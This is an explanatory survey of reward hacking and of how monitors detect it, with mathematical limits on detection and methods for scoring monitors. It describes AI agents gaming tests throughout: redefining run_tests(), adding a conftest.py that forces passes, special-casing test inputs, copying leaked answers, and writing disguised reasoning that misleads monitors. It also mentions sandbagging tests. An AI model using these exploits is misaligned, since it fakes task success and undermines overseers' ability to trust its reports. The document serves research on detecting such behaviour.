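# When monitors can detect reward hacking

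## Proxy rewards, true rewards and what a monitor sees

Reward hacking happens when an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. The score usually comes from something a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests, while the designers care about something broader, such as whether the program works. Developers who worry about this often add a monitor, which is a model, rule or classifier that reads evidence of what the system did and flags runs that look like cheating. Whether a monitor can succeed depends on what traces the cheating leaves and which of them it can read.

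Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, gave LeetCode programming problems to Qwen3-4B, a small language model. A submission earned 0.5 points if the code compiled and another 3.0 if it passed every unit test (a small check that runs the code on a known input). The problem statement included the name of the function that would check the code, run_tests(). If a submission defines its own run_tests(), Python calls that version and the real tests never run. Some of the model's replacements did nothing, and others printed the test values without comparing them to anything. A wrong solution with such a function attached earned 3.5 points, the same as a correct solution.

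The model learned this trick through reinforcement learning. At each step, it wrote 16 attempts at each of 16 problems, a program scored them, and the algorithm adjusted the model to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely, regardless of why they scored well. The model initially solved about 20% of these problems, so on a typical one most attempts earned 0.5 or nothing, and the score of an attempt that redefined run_tests() stood out as much as a real solution's would have. In all ten unmonitored training runs, exploits eventually outnumbered correct answers.

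The points in this experiment are the proxy reward, the score that training or evaluation uses. The true reward is how well the agent did what its designers intended, which here means whether the code solves the problem. An exploit is a specific way to raise the proxy reward without serving the true reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives more familiar examples of proxies, such as user ratings for helpful conversation and benchmark scores for competence. The problem is older than language models. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which gave the first formal definition, describes a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups and ignored the track.

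### Why the score gap cannot simply be read off

The score gap is the proxy reward minus the true reward on a single run. Large gaps could reveal exploits, but computing the gap requires the true reward, and designers who could measure that on every run would train on it instead of the proxy. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, call the true reward "often unavailable".

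Experimenters can compute the gap between proxy and true reward because they built the loophole and have the correct answers. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, held back 12 hidden tests per programming problem and used them only to label runs. A developer could, and probably should, include hidden tests in the reward, but those tests then become part of the proxy, and the model can still exploit whatever they don't check. A developer could also pay people to examine a sample of runs closely, but a monitor would have to cover the rest.

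Even measuring the gap between proxy and true reward would not show whether an agent cheated. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a simulated office task in which an agent matches orders to delivery records and sees a score equal to the share of listed orders it has marked complete. Three scripted runs each scored 1.0 with only half the orders right. In one, the agent worked through every order but made mistakes. In another, it marked three orders complete without doing them, and in the third, it deleted the three unfinished orders from the list. The gap is 0.5 in all three runs, but the run with the mistakes is an honest failure because the agent did not manipulate the score.

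A run can also pass the hidden tests and still contain a shortcut. Jiang and colleagues found 150 such cases among the coding runs they collected. In nearly all of them, the agent had written a routine that worked in general but added special cases for the visible inputs. Jiang and colleagues count these as shortcuts, along with failed attempts, such as when an agent deletes a failing test but its score stays low because another test still fails. Studies that count only successful exploits use a slightly different definition, and the same monitor can score better or worse depending on which definition is used.

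*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the distinction between hacked and legitimate reward as "a property of how the reward was obtained", so a monitor has to examine the run as well as the reward value.

### What a monitor may see

The final output (the submitted code, file or report) is the easiest thing to check. It is enough to reveal the LeetCode exploit, because the submission contains the fake run_tests(). *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the output is not enough, from Terminal-Bench 3, a set of tasks for AI agents. The task was to group telecom records that belong to the same entity. One run built a matching program from the files provided. Another run found the task's public source repository, downloaded the hidden answer labels and converted them into the required format. Both earned full reward, and the copied file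 contains no record of where its contents came from.

A log of the agent's actions and tool results (commands, edits and test output) would show the download, but such logs can be long enough to make a hack hard to find. Li and colleagues assembled 169 hacked runs by agents doing machine-learning research, most with exploits the researchers had inserted. The median run had 264 commands and over a million characters of text, and the median number of hacking commands was one. An action log also leaves out the agent's reasons, so an odd edit may be a cheat or a mistake.

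*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers, can contain evidence of intent that the final patch and the tool log lack. How much the reasoning helps a monitor varies a good deal. Monitorability is how accurately a given monitor can predict a stated property of an agent's behaviour from the evidence it receives. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of models that reuse the same layers several times, reports much lower monitorability from actions alone than from the reasoning. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave three monitors the same coding exploits with and without the reasoning. On one of their two benchmarks, the monitors caught most exploits either way, though the smallest monitor missed more of some models' exploits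 when it could not read the reasoning.

Reasoning can also be useless as evidence. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists the main ways this happens: a model may reason illegibly, in an encoded form, or without writing its reasoning out. Some models write no chain of thought at all, as was the case with Qwen3-4B on the LeetCode problems it solved or only appeared to solve.

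A monitor can also use the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it produces each piece of text. An activation probe is a small classifier that turns these numbers into a score. Jiang and colleagues' probe uses activations that the coding agent has computed anyway, so it needs no second language model and can score an answer while the agent is still writing it. The score comes with no explanation, so a reviewer has no quotation or command to check it against. It also depends heavily on the already sorted examples that the probe is trained on. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses activations from two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on reward-hacking examples and one on ordinary instructions. A classifier trained on such a pair could pick up any difference between the two versions, not only the hacking.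 Outsiders who use a model over the internet usually have no access to its activations.

Host-side logs come from the machine that runs the agent and computes the score. They record which files the agent could reach, what went into the scoring and where the reward came from, all of which an ordinary transcript omits. Zheng and colleagues detected reward hacking with 96% accuracy using such evidence, against 36% for a detector that had only the transcript. The two detectors also differed in other ways, so the logs may not explain the whole gap. Logs also have to be interpreted. In the telecom case, the submitted file had the right location, format and contents, so the run could be identified as a shortcut only by judging what the downloaded files were.

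Giving a capable monitor all the available information may be right, but Kezendirane found that extra information could lead a small monitor, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to raise more false alarms. When it received a list of state changes as well as the full action log, it caught 13 of 14 exploit attempts, up from 10, but it also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures, up from 10.

### From announced exploits to invisible ones

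Take an agent that has to repair a faulty function until its tests pass, and that can edit files in the project.

A model's reasoning or code comments may describe the exploit openly, which makes it easy to detect for a monitor that can read English. Rogero quotes reasoning from OpenAI models in training that includes the sentence "We can circumvent verify to always return true." *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, describes similar cases from OpenAI's o3. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote code that fetched the correct answer the scoring system had already computed, and added a comment explaining what the code did.

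The exploit may also show only in the actions. For example, an agent may add a file called conftest.py, which Python's usual test runner loads automatically, with a few lines that make every test pass. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) sorts the reasoning behind such code by how much it reveals. Some reasoning acknowledges the cheat, some disguises it (for instance, by calling the new file an anti-tampering measure), and some hides it and reads like a good-faith attempt at the problem. Disguised reasoning is arguably worse than no reasoning, since a monitor that accepts the false explanation may dismiss an edit that would have looked suspicious on its own.

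An exploit that looks like ordinary work is even harder to detect. The agent leaves the tests alone and edits only the function, but the new code recognises the tests' inputs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes coding agents that branch on sample inputs and expected strings, or shape a program's logic around the visible tests. Honest programmers also read the tests, so reading them doesn't show that an agent is cheating. METR's reviewers found that telling a clever optimisation from a brittle hack often takes knowledge of the field. Li and colleagues observe that in long research runs, each action can look like normal progress.

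Finally, the evidence may be the same as in an honest run. Suppose the agent has read a text containing the reference solution, and copies it out after a page of sensible analysis. An honest agent could have written the same page and the same code. Wang and colleagues came close to this with mathematics problems in which the correct answer was hidden as the question number. Their models learned to produce what looked like working and arrive at that number. This is implicit reward hacking, in which the chain of thought does not mention the exploit. The working sometimes contained a mistake that led to the right number, which a careful reader might catch. The researchers confirmed the copying by planting a wrong number and checking that the model then failed. When the evidence is identical, even a more capable monitor cannot distinguish the hack from an honest run.

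The difficulty of detecting an exploit therefore depends on what the monitor is shown as well as on the agent. The copied telecom answers can't be detected from the final file, but they are fairly easy to spot in the command log.

### Three uses of a monitor

Most monitors review runs after they finish. METR used one model to search another's transcripts for cheating, but it raised many false alarms, so METR used it only to choose which runs people should read. OpenAI does something similar on a larger scale. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand, its monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff. Reviewing a finished run lets the monitor use the whole transcript, and a false alarm only takes up a reviewer's time, but the agent has already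 acted by then.

A monitor meant to stop a run must decide quickly and on partial evidence, and a false alarm interrupts honest work. Zheng and colleagues found that exploits typically emerge midway, after a stretch of legitimate work, so the monitor may have little evidence until shortly before the damage. Their system checks events as they arrive and can catch some violations before the scoring program computes a reward.

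The remaining use of a monitor is to shape training. The developer subtracts points from runs that the monitor flags, or discards those runs so that the model does not learn from them. Wong and colleagues tried both. The agent then learns from the monitor's flags, so training favors avoiding them whether or not the agent has stopped cheating. METR warned in 2025 that such penalties would encourage subtler exploits. The same pressure can arise without training. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that an operator who automatically reruns an agent until the monitor flags nothing is selecting for runs that get past the monitor.

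### How to score a monitor

A monitor's true positive rate is the share of reward-hacking runs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of other runs it flags. With the fuller evidence, Kezendirane's small monitor flagged 13 of the 14 runs with exploit attempts, a true positive rate of 93%. It also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures and 4 of the 9 honest successes, a false positive rate of 55% (24 of 44). With a differently worded prompt, the same model flagged no honest runs but caught only 4 exploit attempts.

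Both rates change with how readily the monitor flags runs, so researchers also report AUC, which doesn't depend on the flagging threshold. AUC is the chance that the monitor gives a random hacking run a higher suspicion score than a random other run, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Kezendirane compared the 14 exploit attempts with the 29 honest failures whose score exceeded their real progress, which makes 406 pairs. The prompt that led the monitor to flag more readily had an AUC of 0.70, or about 284 pairs in the right order, and the cautious prompt had 0.64. The new wording mostly changed how readily the monitor flagged runs, and had little effect on its ability to tell cheating from failing.

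When cheating is rare, even a monitor with a low false positive rate can give a reviewer mostly false flags. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, one of its collections of software tasks. At that rate, 1,000 runs would include 7 with hacking. A monitor with a 2% false positive rate, the level Khursheed and colleagues set for theirs, would flag about 20 of the honest runs. Even if it caught all 7 hacking runs, about three-quarters of its flags would be false.

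## Mathematical limits on detection

A monitor may miss a hack because the monitor is weak, or because the evidence is too thin for any monitor to detect the hack. Probability theory helps distinguish these cases by showing the limits of what even a perfect monitor could detect from the same evidence. It is also relevant to whether a proxy reward can be exploited in the first place.

### When a proxy leaves room for exploits

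A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and the rule may involve chance. A policy's value under a reward function is the average total reward it earns, usually with later rewards counting for less. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the value under one and lowers it under the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of one point per clean room. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets more proxy reward but less true reward than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided each policy always cleans a fixed set of rooms. Leaving out the kitchen can give two policies the same proxy reward when their true rewards differ, but it never ranks the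 worse policy higher.

That proviso matters. Suppose a robot that can act at random always cleans the attic and kitchen, and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten. It averages 1.9 proxy points and 2.9 true points. If it switches to cleaning only the attic and bedroom every time, its proxy reward rises to 2 and its true reward falls to 2.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the action probabilities of some policy in the set can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set and neither is trivial (a trivial reward gives every policy the same value), they are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies in the same order. A proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward is therefore either hackable or trivial.

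The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. The value is therefore linear in these visit counts under either reward function. Two linear functions that rank policies differently must increase in different directions, so some small step raises one and lowers the other. Any open set of policies contains two that differ by such a step. Considering only nearly optimal or only nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the problem, since those sets also contain open sets.

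Finite sets of policies are an exception. Skalse and colleagues concluded that if at least two policies in such a set have different visit counts, there is always a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward, as with the robot that ignores the kitchen. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by also requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, they always do. If the true reward favors one of the two, a non-trivial proxy either favors the same one, which makes it equivalent, or favors the other, which makes it hackable. The correction is minor, and the paper also proves the theorem about open sets by a different method.

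It is less clear how far that theorem applies to a language model. A network has far fewer adjustable weights than there are texts it might have to continue, so the policies it can reach are a small subset of all policies and need not contain an open set. For infinite sets without open subsets, Skalse and colleagues found one example that allows a safe proxy and another where the same construction fails. They also write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since training may never reach the policies that make the proxy hackable.

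A proof that exploits exist is a reason to want a monitor, but a developer can't tell from it whether one would work. The definition of hackability compares only the average rewards under two policies, not the traces that either policy leaves. The LeetCode reward, for example, was hackable, but anyone who read the submitted code could see the fake run_tests().

### The most any monitor can achieve

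How well a monitor can detect reward hacking depends on how much the evidence from hacking runs differs from the evidence from other runs. Let e be all the evidence the monitor receives about a run, such as a transcript. Let P(e) be the probability that a hacking run produces e, and Q(e) the probability that another run does. If the monitor flags a certain set of values of e, its true positive rate is the sum of P(e) over that set, and its false positive rate is the sum of Q(e) over the same set.

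The difference between the two rates is therefore the sum of P(e) − Q(e) over the flagged values. To make it as large as possible, a monitor should flag exactly those values for which P(e) is greater than Q(e). The difference it then achieves is called the total variation distance between P and Q. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Flagging some evidence only part of the time can't beat this, because it only scales down some of the terms. So for every monitor:

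true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

Researchers studying how to detect AI-generated material use the same inequality. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies it to tools for telling students' writing from a model's. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), on generated images, derives it from Le Cam's lemma, under which the share of positives a detector misses plus its false positive rate is at least 1 minus the distance.

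Suppose that 60% of hacking runs contain a telltale sign, such as an edit to a test file, that 2% of other runs contain it too, and that the runs are otherwise alike. The total variation distance between the two groups is 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58, which is also the gap between the true and false positive rates of a monitor that flags every run with the sign. This distance implies that catching 90% of hacks requires a false positive rate of at least 32%. In this example the required rate is about 76%, because the monitor can catch the remaining hacks only by flagging runs without the sign at random.

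The distance also limits AUC. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) shows that no detector has an AUC above 1/2 + d − d²/2 when the distance is d. For a distance of 0.58, the limit is 0.91. Some pairs of distributions reach this limit, but ranking runs by the telltale sign alone gives an AUC of only 0.79.

The distance depends only on the runs and on what the monitor receives, so a more capable monitor can't increase it. Extra evidence can increase the distance and never reduces it, although a real monitor may use that evidence badly. When Kezendirane's small model received the added list of state changes, it flagged exploits 36 percentage points more often than honest failures, down from 43 without the list.

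Nobody can calculate the distance directly for something as complicated as an agent's transcript, but a monitor's results can be used to estimate its minimum. The rates of 93% and 55% for Kezendirane's monitor suggest a distance of at least 0.38, though this is rough because there were only 14 exploit attempts. Estimating the maximum is much harder because a better monitor might always exist, so a hack that every monitor has missed so far may still be detectable.

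### When the evidence is the same

If hacking runs and other runs produce evidence with the same distribution, the distance between the two distributions is zero and every monitor flags both kinds of run at the same rate. A monitor that flags 30% of the hacks also flags 30% of the other runs, and its AUC is 0.5. An agent that copies a leaked solution after a page of sensible analysis produces nearly the same evidence as one that doesn't hack.

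Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a training record can be in the same position, even if it contains every prompt, response and verdict, as well as the model's weights. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), an automatic checker accepts or rejects each response. They assume that the checker accepts every correct response, and they call any incorrect response it accepts a hack, so their definition includes honest mistakes.

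In one possible world, all the accepted responses are correct, and in another, some are wrong. The checker gives the same verdicts in both, so the model receives the same rewards and learns the same things, and the record has the same distribution. An alarm that uses only the record is therefore equally likely to go off in either world. Moya and colleagues also prove that no adjustment to training based on the record alone is guaranteed to make hacks rarer without also making correct responses rarer.

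These proofs treat any answer key that fits the checker's verdicts as possible. A monitor with programming knowledge can rule out most of these keys. For example, it can detect that a function which only returns the expected values of three tests doesn't sort lists in general. The theorem therefore limits monitors whose only information about correctness comes from the checker. A language model that reads code usually has more information than that, though it may have little more on problems that are too hard for it to judge.

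To get around this limit, Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted responses to find out whether they are correct. Each audit eliminates the answer keys that disagree with it. In their experiments, including one with a language model, training with partial audits reduced hacks and increased correct responses. The wrong number that Wang and colleagues planted also provided new evidence, because it made copying and solving produce different answers.

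If the distance is small but not zero, a developer can compensate by pooling many runs. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) works this out for text. Suppose some feature is 10 percentage points more common in hacking runs than in other runs, which is too small a difference to classify a single run reliably. If a batch contains either only hacks or no hacks, the developer can measure how often the feature appears in it and check which of the two expected rates is closer. For n independent runs and a difference of δ, the probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed hacking batch are each at most exp(−nδ²/2), so about 920 runs are enough to bring both below 1%.

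Real batches mix hacks with other runs, which makes pooling much harder. If only 0.7% of the runs are hacks, the difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 0.07, and by the same formula the developer would need about 19 million runs. The developer would then know that some of the runs were hacks, but not which ones.

### What reading the reasoning can add

Developers can often choose whether to show a monitor the model's chain of thought. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) works out how much seeing it can help. The paper describes a run with four variables: the prompt X, the reasoning Z, the output O and the property Y that the monitor has to predict, such as whether the code special-cases the tests. The model writes Z after reading X, and writes O after reading both. Y depends only on X and O.

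Anwar and colleagues compare two ideal monitors, which know all the relevant probabilities and guess the most likely value of Y, a property of the output. One monitor sees only the prompt. The other sees the prompt and the reasoning but not the output, so it considers each output the model might write and how likely that output is to have the property. Anwar and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between these monitors the uplift. They prove that it is between 0 and √(2I), where I is the mutual information between Y and the reasoning, given the prompt.

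Mutual information measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the property, on average, for someone who already knows the prompt. It is measured here in nats, and learning the result of a fair coin flip provides about 0.69 nats. If the reasoning provides 0.005 nats, the uplift is at most √0.01, or 0.1. A monitor that is right 70% of the time from the prompt alone could then be right at most 80% of the time with the reasoning as well.

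The proof bounds the gain in accuracy by the sum of the changes that a piece of reasoning makes to the probabilities of the possible values of Y. Pinsker's inequality limits that sum in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The average of this divergence over all runs is I. The first step is looser than necessary, because the gain depends on the probability of a single value, which can change by at most half the sum. The bound can therefore be tightened to √(I/2), or 0.05 in the example.

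These bounds are useful mainly when the reasoning contains very little information. For a yes-or-no property, a monitor that sees only the prompt is right at least half the time, so the uplift can't be more than 0.5. Once I is above 0.125 nats, √(2I) exceeds 0.5 and adds no further limit. Anwar and colleagues also calculate how much information a given accuracy requires when the prompt leaves yes and no about equally likely. An accuracy of 70% requires at least 0.12 bits (a fair coin flip is worth one bit), 90% requires 0.53 and 99% requires 0.92. Going from 90% to 99% therefore takes almost as much additional information as going from 70% to 90%.

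Uplift is a poor measure when hacking is rare. Suppose again that 0.7% of runs are hacks, and that the telltale sign appears in the reasoning of 60% of the hacks and 2% of the other runs. When the sign is present, the probability of a hack is only about 17%. The best guess is "no hack" with or without the sign, so the uplift is zero. But a reviewer who read only the runs with the sign would find 60% of the hacks by reading 2.4% of the runs.

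### Why informative reasoning may not be enough

Under the assumptions of Anwar and colleagues, reasoning unrelated to the output can't help a monitor. They also prove that reasoning closely related to the output can fail to help, because the information it provides about the output has two parts, one about the property the monitor is checking for and one about everything else, and the first can be zero.

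For example, suppose a model picks one of two sorting methods at random and, independently, decides whether to write honest code or code that recognises the test inputs. If its reasoning only names the sorting method, a reader learns one bit about the output and nothing about whether the model cheated. This weakens the argument that a model which has to reason in writing to solve a task will reveal any cheating. If the model needs the reasoning, the reasoning must be informative about the output, but not necessarily about the exploit. Anwar and colleagues tried a training reward that encourages reasoning that predicts the output. It often helps, but for the same reason it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will be informative about a particular property of the output.

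Real monitors also do worse than ideal ones. Anwar and colleagues prove that a real monitor's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the ideal monitor's, where ε measures how far its probabilities are from the ideal monitor's. They also prove that ε is at most the sum of two errors, the information gap and the elicitation error. The information gap is the monitor's error in predicting the output from the reasoning. It is large if, for instance, the agent reasons in a code that the monitor can't read. The elicitation error is the monitor's error in judging whether a given output has the property. For example, a monitor may correctly predict that the agent will add a conftest.py file but accept the false explanation that the file prevents tampering. If the information gap is 0.005 nats and the elicitation error is 0.015 nats, the monitor loses at most 20 percentage points of accuracy.

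The two errors have different remedies. A monitor that uses the agent's own model to predict the output has no information gap, which may explain why a model trained to reason in a hidden code is its own best monitor. Such a monitor can still misjudge what it predicts. Reducing elicitation error requires a more capable monitor, more computation or better instructions. Anwar and colleagues expect this error to be the larger one for now, because current models are not very good at hiding their reasoning in ordinary-looking text. The formula gives only an upper limit, though, and a language model that reads some reasoning and answers "hack" may not have predicted the output at all. It is hard to tell which error caused such a monitor's mistakes.

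In this framework, an ideal monitor that reads the output is always at least as accurate as one that reads only the reasoning, but a real monitor can be more accurate when it reads only the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues explain this with usable information, which counts only what a reader of limited ability can extract. A long program may fully determine whether it contains a hack, but a small model may find it much easier to understand a sentence of reasoning that describes the plan. Total variation distance also ignores how hard information is to extract, so a large distance doesn't mean that any existing monitor can use it.

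### Where the assumptions fail

Anwar and colleagues assume that the property depends only on the prompt and the output. The telecom case violates this assumption if the output is the submitted file, because an honest run could have submitted the same file. The reasoning might mention the download without making the file's contents easier to predict, so a monitor could learn about the hack from reasoning that provides no information about the output. Their theorem rules this out. The √(2I) bound still holds, because its proof doesn't involve the output.

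Counting the agent's commands as part of the output fixes the problem in the telecom case. It doesn't show why the agent did something, for example whether it deleted a record to raise its score or by mistake. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical framework may not suit cases where the monitor has to detect a property of the AI model's computation, or of the AI model itself.

The limits also depend on a clear definition of a hack. Moving borderline runs, such as Jiang and colleagues' 150 shortcuts that passed the hidden tests, from one group to the other changes P and Q, and therefore the distance between them, even if the agent and the monitor stay the same. Labelling mistakes also affect the measured distance. If 10% of the runs labelled as hacks are honest and 10% of those labelled honest are hacks, the distance between the labelled groups is 80% of the real one, so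 0.58 becomes 0.46. With these labels, a perfect monitor would appear to catch 90% of hacks with a false positive rate of 10%.

Honest runs may also not share a single distribution. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* makes this point about human writing, which varies between groups of students, while a detector doesn't know which group a student belongs to. Coding tasks vary in a similar way. Edits to test files might appear in 2% of honest runs overall but in 20% of those where the user asked for better tests. A monitor that flags such edits would wrongly flag one in five honest runs in that group. If 60% of hacks there still include such edits, the monitor's detection rate would exceed its false positive rate by at most 0.40.

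Finally, P describes the hacks of a particular agent at a particular time. If penalties during training make the hacks subtler, P moves closer to Q, and an estimate of the distance between them made before training will be too high.

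## How a monitor's sensitivity is measured

To calculate a monitor's true positive rate, researchers must identify which runs were hacks by some means other than the monitor. They have several methods for this, but all of them mislabel some runs, which distorts the measured rate.

### Finding out which runs were hacks

Many coding studies, including the one by Jiang and colleagues, label runs using held-out tests, which the agent never sees. A program that passes only the visible tests may contain an honest mistake instead of a hack. Some hacks also pass the held-out tests, as the 150 shortcuts in that study did.

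Researchers can also set a task that nobody can complete honestly, so that any pass is a cheat. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, Guan, Wang and colleagues took coding problems from a public benchmark and required running times or program lengths meant to be unachievable. Labelling every pass as a cheat is correct only if the task really is impossible. If researchers set a length limit by shrinking a known solution, a model that writes very terse code may meet it honestly. If they make the limit extremely tight, an agent may take it for a typo, change it to something sensible and solve the problem properly. Whether that counts as a hack depends on what the instructions allowed. The method also labels an agent as honest if it tries to cheat and fails.

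Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in text games such as Wordle and gave the agent a simulated file system alongside each game. In 13 single-player games, a hidden file contains the solution. Five of these games also have a bug in their source code, which the agent can read. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, the bug lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one. In eight two-player games, the agent can find a file with its opponent's instructions, or edit text that its opponent will see. Software around the game checks every action and records a hack when the agent opens the hidden file or uses the bug, so no person or model has to judge the run. Agents triggered a planted exploit in 17% of three-game runs, averaged over twelve models and the four types of exploit.

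These records show what the agent did but not why. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. The standard instructions for Wordle don't forbid reading other files. Many of the labels are probably still right, because some agents used the exploits even when the prompt explicitly prohibited hacking, and models that had hacked once in a series of Wordle games almost always did so again. The method also requires a game with no other bugs, because the software records only the planted exploits, and an agent that used a different bug would be counted as honest.

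People can recognise exploits that tests and logs weren't designed to catch. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) had people verify the labels in TRACE, a benchmark of 517 synthetic coding runs covering 54 categories of exploit. Human review is slow and, as METR found, can require specialist knowledge. Reviewers also tend to read the same transcript as the monitor, so if a hack leaves no evidence there, both miss it and the monitor's score doesn't fall.

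Reviewers and monitors may also apply different definitions. In two of the sabotage tests that Guan and colleagues used, the monitor often flagged agents that attempted the sabotage and failed. These flags were false positives under the labels. The researchers considered this misleading and filtered out some of the cases.

Even a perfect record of an agent's actions sometimes doesn't show why it gave an answer. If a prompt hints at an answer and the model gives that answer, the hint may or may not be the reason. Researchers therefore run the same prompt many times with and without the hint and compare how often the answer appears. A difference shows that the hint affected some runs, but not which ones. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that this comparison usually can't reliably identify unaffected runs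 either, because the hint may have influenced a run that ended in a different answer.

### Three kinds of evaluation

Guan and colleagues combined several of these labelling methods in a suite of 13 evaluations, which they divide into three types.

Intervention evaluations use matched arms, one with an addition to the prompt and one without. In one evaluation, the researchers add a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case. In another, they tell the model that it won't be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of dangerous subjects, and check whether it starts giving wrong answers. The monitor has to decide whether the addition influenced the model's behaviour. The researchers tell the monitor in both arms that the addition was in the prompt, so that what it sees differs only in the model's output.

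Process evaluations use problems with a few known routes to the answer. In one physics question, the model must calculate the speed of a muon (a short-lived particle) from its lifetime and the distance it travels. Experts listed three routes, each using named results such as the Lorentz factor. A model that gets the right answer almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find it in the reasoning. A model that gets the wrong answer may have used a valid route but made an arithmetic mistake, so these evaluations have no reliable negative examples. Guan and colleagues therefore set the true negative rate to 1 and measure only the true positive rate.

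Outcome-property evaluations take their labels from what the agent did. They include the impossible coding tasks, several sabotage tests and Flaky-tools. In Flaky-tools, the agent lacks a tool or information it needs for a task and may lie about having finished.

Only the outcome-property evaluations test for reward hacking directly. A model that reports following a professor's hint might still not report editing a test. Guan and colleagues include the other types partly because well-behaved models provide few hacks to detect, and they report some correlation between harmless and misbehaviour-related evaluations on current models. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) ran into this shortage of hacks when it used the public version of the suite. The model DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the suite's one outcome-property dataset, so there was no misbehaviour for a monitor to detect.

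For each run, the monitor gets only the chain of thought, only the actions (tool calls, their results and the final answer), or everything. The monitor was usually GPT-5 Thinking with high reasoning effort.

### Why not use F1?

F1 is a common summary of a classifier's performance. It is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and precision, the share of flagged runs that really are hacks. Both precision and F1 depend on how common hacks are. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of hacks and clears 99% of other runs. If half of the runs are hacks, its F1 is 0.99. If 1% are hacks, about half of its flags are false and its F1 falls to 0.66, although the monitor is just as good at telling hacks from other runs. A researcher comparing two models could therefore mistake a difference in how often they hack for a difference in how easy they are to monitor.

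F1 also ignores true negatives. If 90% of runs are hacks, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 0.95.

Guan and colleagues instead use g-mean², which is the true positive rate times the true negative rate. The monitor whose rates are both 99% gets 0.98 however common hacks are, the monitor that flags everything gets 0, and one that flips a coin gets 0.25. Their monitors often had true negative rates near 1, so g-mean² was often close to the share of hacks caught.

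### Scoring a monitor when nobody knows which runs to flag

An intervention evaluation can't yield an ordinary true positive rate, because nobody knows which runs the hint influenced. Guan and colleagues instead use the minimal-criterion true positive rate, which starts from the smallest share of hinted answers that the hint must account for.

Their example is a question with four options. Without a hint, the model guesses, so it picks any given option 25% of the time. With a hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it gives the hinted answer with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. The hint has raised the rate by 0.60. At least 0.60/0.85 of the hinted answers, or about 71%, are therefore attributable to the hint. The monitor's score is:

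minimal-criterion true positive rate = share of hinted answers flagged ÷ attributable share, up to a maximum of 1

A monitor that flags half of the hinted answers scores 0.50/0.706, or about 0.71. (That this is so close to the attributable share is a coincidence.)

The score is lenient. In the example, the model followed the hint in 80 of every 85 hinted answers. A monitor could flag only 60 of the 85, missing at least 20 of those 80, and still get the maximum score. The score also doesn't depend on which runs the monitor flags.

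In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a hint-caused answer as one that the model would not have given without the hint. They prove that the minimal-criterion rate is an upper limit on the share of these answers that the monitor catches, and they also derive a lower limit. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 170 of 200 runs with the hint, and that the hint caused 120 of these answers while the other 50 would have happened anyway. Suppose also that the monitor flags 85 of the 170 runs. If all 85 are hint-caused, it has caught 85 of 120, or 71%. If they include all 50 of the others, it has caught only 35 of 120, or 29%. More runs wouldn't show which figure is closer to the truth. The two limits are certain to be equal only if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, so Guan and colleagues recommend open-ended questions that are hard to answer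 correctly by chance.

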